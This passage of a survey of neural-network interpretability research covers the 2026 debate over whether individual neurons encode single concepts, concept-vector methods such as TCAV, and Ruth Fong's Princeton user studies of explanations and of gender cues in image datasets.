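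By 2026 the debate had moved mainly to language models, where a neuron responds to pieces of text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) restates the standard view of these models, that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron, for instance, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

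The essay also covers image networks. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found what looked like a car detector spread across a set of dog neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). It became a standard example of a concept hidden in a combination of neurons. Cammarata now considers that interpretation a mistake, because "nothing reads that combination" in the later layers. The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed almost impossible to interpret, but Cammarata reports that at least 99% of its neurons become easy to understand with improvements to the architecture. Since Fong and Vedaldi took their GoogLeNet activations from one of its last layers, some of the spreading of concepts across neurons that they measured may be due to old network designs.

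Anthropic published similar findings in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a language model's output. One neuron fires on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

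### Whether the two views conflict

Cammarata's estimate is about how many jobs a neuron has, while the figures of 8 and 64 are about how many neurons it takes to recognise a person or an airplane, so they don't contradict each other. In the three-neuron example, each neuron has one clear job, but detecting a dog still takes all three.

Several of the 2026 results even support the idea that networks spread concepts across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tried to detect harmful text with neurons selected for the purpose. These neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as single neurons did in Net2Vec. *Language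 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends neurons as a unit of analysis, but the circuit it reports for subject-verb agreement contains about a hundred of them.

Other work has measured how many neurons a whole prediction needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a language model. This raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.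 A single prediction involves many concepts, so these figures do not show how many neurons each concept takes.

The two sides disagree about how many concepts a neuron encodes, though partly over vocabulary. The neuron for grazing animals' torsos encodes several concepts if the list of concepts contains "sheep", "horse" and "cow", but only one if it contains "torso of a grazing animal". Changing the list doesn't resolve every case, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that single neurons explain AlexNet less well than principal components, the combinations along which its activations vary most. This supports Fong and Vedaldi on the network they studied most, but it may not apply to newer designs.

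It is still an open question whether later layers use the combination as a unit or respond to each neuron separately. An experiment could test this by changing several neurons at once while keeping their weighted sum constant. In the invented example, raising the fur neuron by 0.3 and lowering the muzzle neuron by 0.2 leaves the sum for "dog" unchanged. The network's own score for "dog" should then hardly change if the network relies on the combination, but fall if it relies mostly on the muzzle neuron. The experimenter would compare this with changes of the same size that do alter the sum, across many concepts and in both old and new architectures. Fong's 2019 masks also intervene on internal neurons, but they keep or remove whole neurons, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

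### TCAV and interpretable basis decomposition

Two related methods, which other researchers developed independently and also published in 2018, connect concept vectors to the network's decisions. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, learns a vector for a concept such as "stripes", then calculates the share of photographs of a class, such as "zebra", for which a tiny step in that direction would raise the class score. Interpretable basis decomposition, by Zhou and colleagues, breaks the weights behind a class score into a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. The score for "bedroom" might then divide into contributions from "bed", "pillow" and other concepts.

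TCAV comes closer than Net2Vec to showing what the network uses, but because it considers only tiny changes, it has the same saturation problem as gradients. Net2Vec is better at showing how a concept is distributed over the neurons. All three methods depend on the labelled examples that define each concept, a weakness Fong later studied at Princeton.

### Interactive similarity overlays

Fong also worked on a way to explore a layer without choosing concepts in advance. *Interactive Similarity Overlays* (2021), an interactive web article by Fong, Mordvintsev, Vedaldi and Chris Olah, presents the method. When the user moves the mouse over a patch of an image, the tool compares the network's activations there with those at every other patch, in the same image and in others. It then brightens the patches where the activations are most alike.

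With the mouse on a dog's ear, for example, a user can see whether the network represents other dogs' ears similarly. Fong describes three uses. A user can show the same picture at several layers to see how the representation changes with depth, or show several pictures of the same kind of object to see which parts the network treats as corresponding. The user can also rotate or resize a picture, with a graph of the similarity scores beside it, to see which features the network still represents in the same way. The overlay does not explain why two patches are alike, so the user still has to form a hypothesis and test it by other means.

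The tool compares only the images on the screen. Fong and Devon Ulrich later extended the idea in *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (2024), which lets a user highlight a patch and search a whole dataset for the patches with the most similar activations, measured by cosine similarity.

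## Testing explanations and datasets with Olga Russakovsky at Princeton

In her Oxford thesis, Fong called for work on explaining more kinds of model, building models that are interpretable by design, repairing faulty models, improving the metrics for judging explanations, and making tools for practitioners. At Princeton she has worked mainly on how to judge explanations, often with Olga Russakovsky, who runs the university's Visual AI Lab. Fong had worked with heatmaps and concept vectors, and Russakovsky had built image datasets and studied their biases. Others led their joint papers. Sunnie S. Y. Kim led the first studies of users, Vikram Ramaswamy led the work on concept-based explanations, and Nicole Meister and Dora Zhao jointly led a study of gender in datasets.

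The group's position is that an explanation must help the people who use it, and that researchers have to test whether it does.

### Whether explanations reveal mistakes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

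They compared four methods. Grad-CAM produces post-hoc heatmaps, while the other three are interpretable by design. BagNet scores small patches of the image and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the scores that add up to the prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree uses them to answer a series of yes-or-no questions.

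In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and her co-authors hid the names of the classes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. These were the results for photographs of birds, in per cent:

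| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that participants believed | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Correct class picked from four, model right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Correct class picked from four, model wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |

With Grad-CAM, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who receive an explanation tend to accept the prediction. They did not include a group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. But without a group to show how often people answer "right" by default, the study cannot show how much of the belief came from the explanations.

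The distinction task avoids this problem. Participants using Grad-CAM usually found the correct class when the model was right, but did about as well as random guessing (25%) when it was wrong. Even then, they identified the model's chosen class 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore helped them identify the model's choice, but not decide whether to accept it.

Kim and her co-authors also compared participants' confidence with three automatic measures of how well a heatmap locates the object, including the pointing game, and found almost no correlation. A method's rank in the pointing game is therefore weak evidence of how useful it is to people.

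ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with participants' own ratings. A model that shows all of its reasoning can still be hard to follow if people cannot see the similarities it relies on.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE is unsuitable for prototype methods because it asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hides the activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. This is a fair criticism of the prototype results. Pilot participants found ProtoTree's 511 decision nodes overwhelming, so the HIVE team let people make only the last two decisions. The low score therefore applies to a shortened explanation. But the full version would hardly help people who cannot get through it, and the objection doesn't affect most of the evidence on heatmaps.

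Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would give them up only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones such as self-driving cars.

### How concept explanations depend on the dataset

Concept-based explanations use words instead of the colours of a heatmap. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for the class "bedroom" that lists 37 concepts with their weights, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. Researchers calculate such weights by running the network on a probe dataset, a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts, and looking for correlations between the concepts and the network's output.

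Ramaswamy and his co-authors explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. They also used both datasets to label 123 neurons. The labels were very different for 60 of them, including one labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

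They also learned concept vectors for 32 concepts with each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for each concept had an average cosine below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from the data. This means that a vector learned by a method like Net2Vec, from Fong's earlier work, is only one of several directions that can detect a concept.

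Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often concepts occur. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have the necessary labels.

They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a measure of precision where higher is better, "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the five main concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9 for "toilet" to 9.6 for "screen door". That casts doubt on the idea that the network first finds the fixtures and then infers the room. The comparison favours the classes somewhat, because their scores came from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept scores came from a simple classifier added to an existing network.

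### How many concepts people can handle

The same paper reports an experiment in which 125 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each saw ten images. Those in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could find, and the researchers used the ticks to calculate which of four classes the explanation pointed to. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each class.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
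|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers had selected images for which ticking the concepts correctly would always give the model's answer, so participants fell short of 100% because they missed concepts or saw ones that were not there. Concepts gave little advantage over example pictures, which took less time.

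Ramaswamy and his co-authors conclude that an explanation should use at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds that many methods use. That limit is based on what participants preferred. When offered 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. Participants predicted the model's answer about as well with 8 concepts as with 32, and took much less time, so the results could equally support a lower limit.

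### What users of a real application wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), the team interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Unlike people on Mechanical Turk, they had a particular reason to care about a bird classifier. They ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it.

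Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewers showed three real identifications by Merlin: a correct one, an error that an experienced birder might make, and an error that no person would make. They showed four kinds of explanation for each: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of weighted concepts, and prototypes matched to parts of the bird. The explanations were mock-ups because the team had no access to Merlin's models, and the interviewers told participants this.

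Most participants were curious about how the app worked but would not go to much trouble to find out. One preferred not to know because it would "ruin the mystique". They all wanted practical information. Seven said they would use explanations to decide when to trust an identification, but 14 wanted to learn to identify birds themselves. Others wanted to know how to take photographs that the app could identify more easily.

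Fourteen participants named prototypes as a favourite because they show specific parts of the bird, much as birders do when they teach each other. Ten found the heatmaps too coarse, and participants often said they were "just highlighting the bird". Some also complained that heatmaps did not explain why a region mattered. Concept lists were popular too, although some participants disliked the numbers, and birders wanted more specific terms than "long beak" or "white body".

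A companion paper, *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), examines what the same 20 people said about trust. Participants trusted Merlin in general but still checked individual identifications before accepting them. Some would not use it when more was at stake; the interviewers had asked about identifying a sick bird for a vet and about winning or losing money on a game show. HIVE may overstate how easily experienced users would accept a wrong answer, because its participants had only the photograph and the explanation, while Merlin's users could draw on other evidence, such as their own knowledge of birds.

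### What interactivity improved

Fong and Russakovsky returned to bird identification in *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Indu Panigrahi. The researchers gave 24 participants mock-ups of heatmap, concept and prototype explanations, each in a static version and three interactive ones. Filtering let people hide less important parts with a slider. Overlays showed the name or position of a body part when people moved the mouse over the explanation. Counterfactuals let them edit the bird, for instance by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

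Participants found it easier to connect image regions with named parts when they had overlays, and preferred overlays to static explanations and counterfactuals. Twelve said filtering made explanations less overwhelming because they could control how much they saw. But participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly among the four versions.

Half the participants found the counterfactuals overwhelming, since six features with two options each gave 64 possible birds. But 20 found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct a misreading of a static concept explanation. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying the next, as a scientist would to isolate a cause. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore suggest allowing only one edit at a time.

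The study measured people's reactions more than their understanding, and participants had only about two minutes with each explanation. The paper also warns that users might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed.

### When people prefer an unfaithful explanation

A person may like an explanation that misdescribes the model. The Merlin interviews and the interactivity study used mock-up explanations, so they could not test for this. Interviewees liked the prototypes, but real ones might not be accurate, and HIVE's results for ProtoTree suggest that they may also be much harder to follow than a well-designed drawing.

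Two Merlin users with knowledge of AI asked whether the app identified birds by recognising concepts first, or whether a separate program would produce the explanation afterwards. Another user pointed out that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm people using the app to learn about birds.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, let the user set how faithful and how simple a concept-based explanation should be. Their method splits the network in two. The first part, f, turns an image into features, and the second, g, turns the features into class scores. An algorithm then learns a simpler route from features to scores. One function estimates which concepts are present, and another combines a limited number of them, usually 16 or 32, into scores. The algorithm minimises

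λ₁ L_mimic + λ₂ L_align

L_mimic measures how far the explanation's scores are from the network's, L_align measures how far the estimated concepts are from the labels people gave, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two. The user can make the explanation more faithful by requiring it to match the scores of all classes instead of just the winning class. The user can also make it simpler by having each concept count as a yes or no instead of a probability or an unrestricted number.

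Using yes or no instead of probabilities is simpler, but it can hide differences between photographs. Suppose "bed" has a weight of 2 in the score for "bedroom", and the estimated probability of a bed is 0.95 in one photograph and 0.55 in another. The bed contributes 1.9 and 1.1 to the scores with probabilities, but 2 to both with yes or no.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that explanations became less faithful as they became easier to understand. When an explanation had to match all of a scene classifier's scores, its average distance from them was 2.20 if it used unrestricted numbers and 4.12 if it used only yes or no. The pattern was less regular when the explanation had to match only the winning class. In that test, the yes-or-no version was closer to an indoor-outdoor classifier (7.13) than the unrestricted version was (15.08).

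The settings also changed which concepts appeared. The top three for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow under one setting, and cap, buffet and saucepan under another, although both were yes-or-no explanations of the same network. Two explanations of a scene typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts.

UFO lets the user choose how to balance understandability and faithfulness, but it defines both narrowly. It defines understandability by the form of the explanation, without testing whether people understand it. It defines faithfulness as reproducing the network's scores, which an explanation can do without describing how the network reaches them. The simplest version takes its concepts from human labels and does not use the network's features.

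### Gender in image datasets

A network learns whatever patterns its training images contain. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for visual cues that correlate with gender labels in COCO and OpenImages, two widely used collections of photographs. They trained classifiers to separate pictures labelled "female" from those labelled "male", then hid parts of the pictures and trained again.

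They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other in the right order, so guessing gives 50%. These were the results on COCO:

| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, with the background hidden | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's silhouette filled in | 79.6% |
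| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| Only the average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

The average colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue. On OpenImages it gave 59.1%, a weak signal but well above chance for so little information. Meister and colleagues think the signal arises because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin.

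The labels record how other people perceived someone's gender, in two categories, not the person's gender identity. The researchers took the COCO labels from words in the captions and the OpenImages labels from annotators. The classifier's output is even further from gender identity, and might mean "a person likely to be holding an umbrella". Meister and her co-authors oppose automated gender recognition and used it only to study the data. They add that a cue's presence does not prove that a model trained for another task will use it, or that anyone will be harmed.

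### Blindness or awareness

Many researchers have tried to make models fair by removing information about gender, for instance by covering the people in training images. Meister and her co-authors argue that this cannot fully work, because gender cues are everywhere in the images and removing them all would also remove the objects and scenes a model needs to recognise. They recommend reporting accuracy for each group and using models that take gender into account, such as separate classifiers for different groups.

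As evidence, they examined a method that learns to erase gender cues and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. But the background probably makes up an even larger share of the whole picture, since the average person takes up only 13% to 18% of a COCO picture, depending on the label. The method therefore seems to have concentrated on people, although it still erased about a fifth of the background.

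The best argument for the blind approach is that it does not have to be perfect. Covering the person with a rectangle lowers the AUC from 93.4% to 70.8%, and a model may rely less on cues that are weaker. Covering people also avoids the gender labels that separate classifiers need for training. With separate classifiers, someone also has to assign each new person to a group, using categories that Meister and her co-authors regard as crude. Fong had earlier worked on a method closer to the blind approach. In a 2020 workshop paper listed on her Princeton University page, she, Kurtis Evan David and Qiang Liu trained networks to keep the concept vector for gender at right angles to the vector for a class such as "oven".

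Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by training an ordinary model, a blind one and an aware one for the same task on the same images, then comparing overall accuracy and the gap between groups. The test should include pictures that break the usual pattern, such as women on sports fields. If the blind model reduced the gap as much as the aware one and lost little accuracy, its simplicity would be a reason to prefer it. *Gender Artifacts* measures the cues in the data but does not make this comparison.

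### The five directions since the thesis

At Princeton, Fong has worked mostly on better metrics, through HIVE and the studies that followed it. She has also worked on repairing models. In *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing* (2022), she, Panigrahi and the geologists Ryan Manzuk and Adam Maloof edited a network that outlines fossils in images of ancient reefs. One edited image was enough to change the network's behaviour, but the repair was partial. The network wrongly marked fewer things as fossil but missed more of the real fossils.

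Her main tool for practitioners from this period is *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, which she and Devon Ulrich released as open source. It works with any CNN, and they tried it on medical images and wildlife photographs.

She has done less in the other two directions. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on a model, interpretable by design, that estimates how scenic a landscape looks, but at Princeton she has mostly tested interpretable models built by others. Her published research on explanations has also focused largely on image classifiers, which she studied at Oxford.
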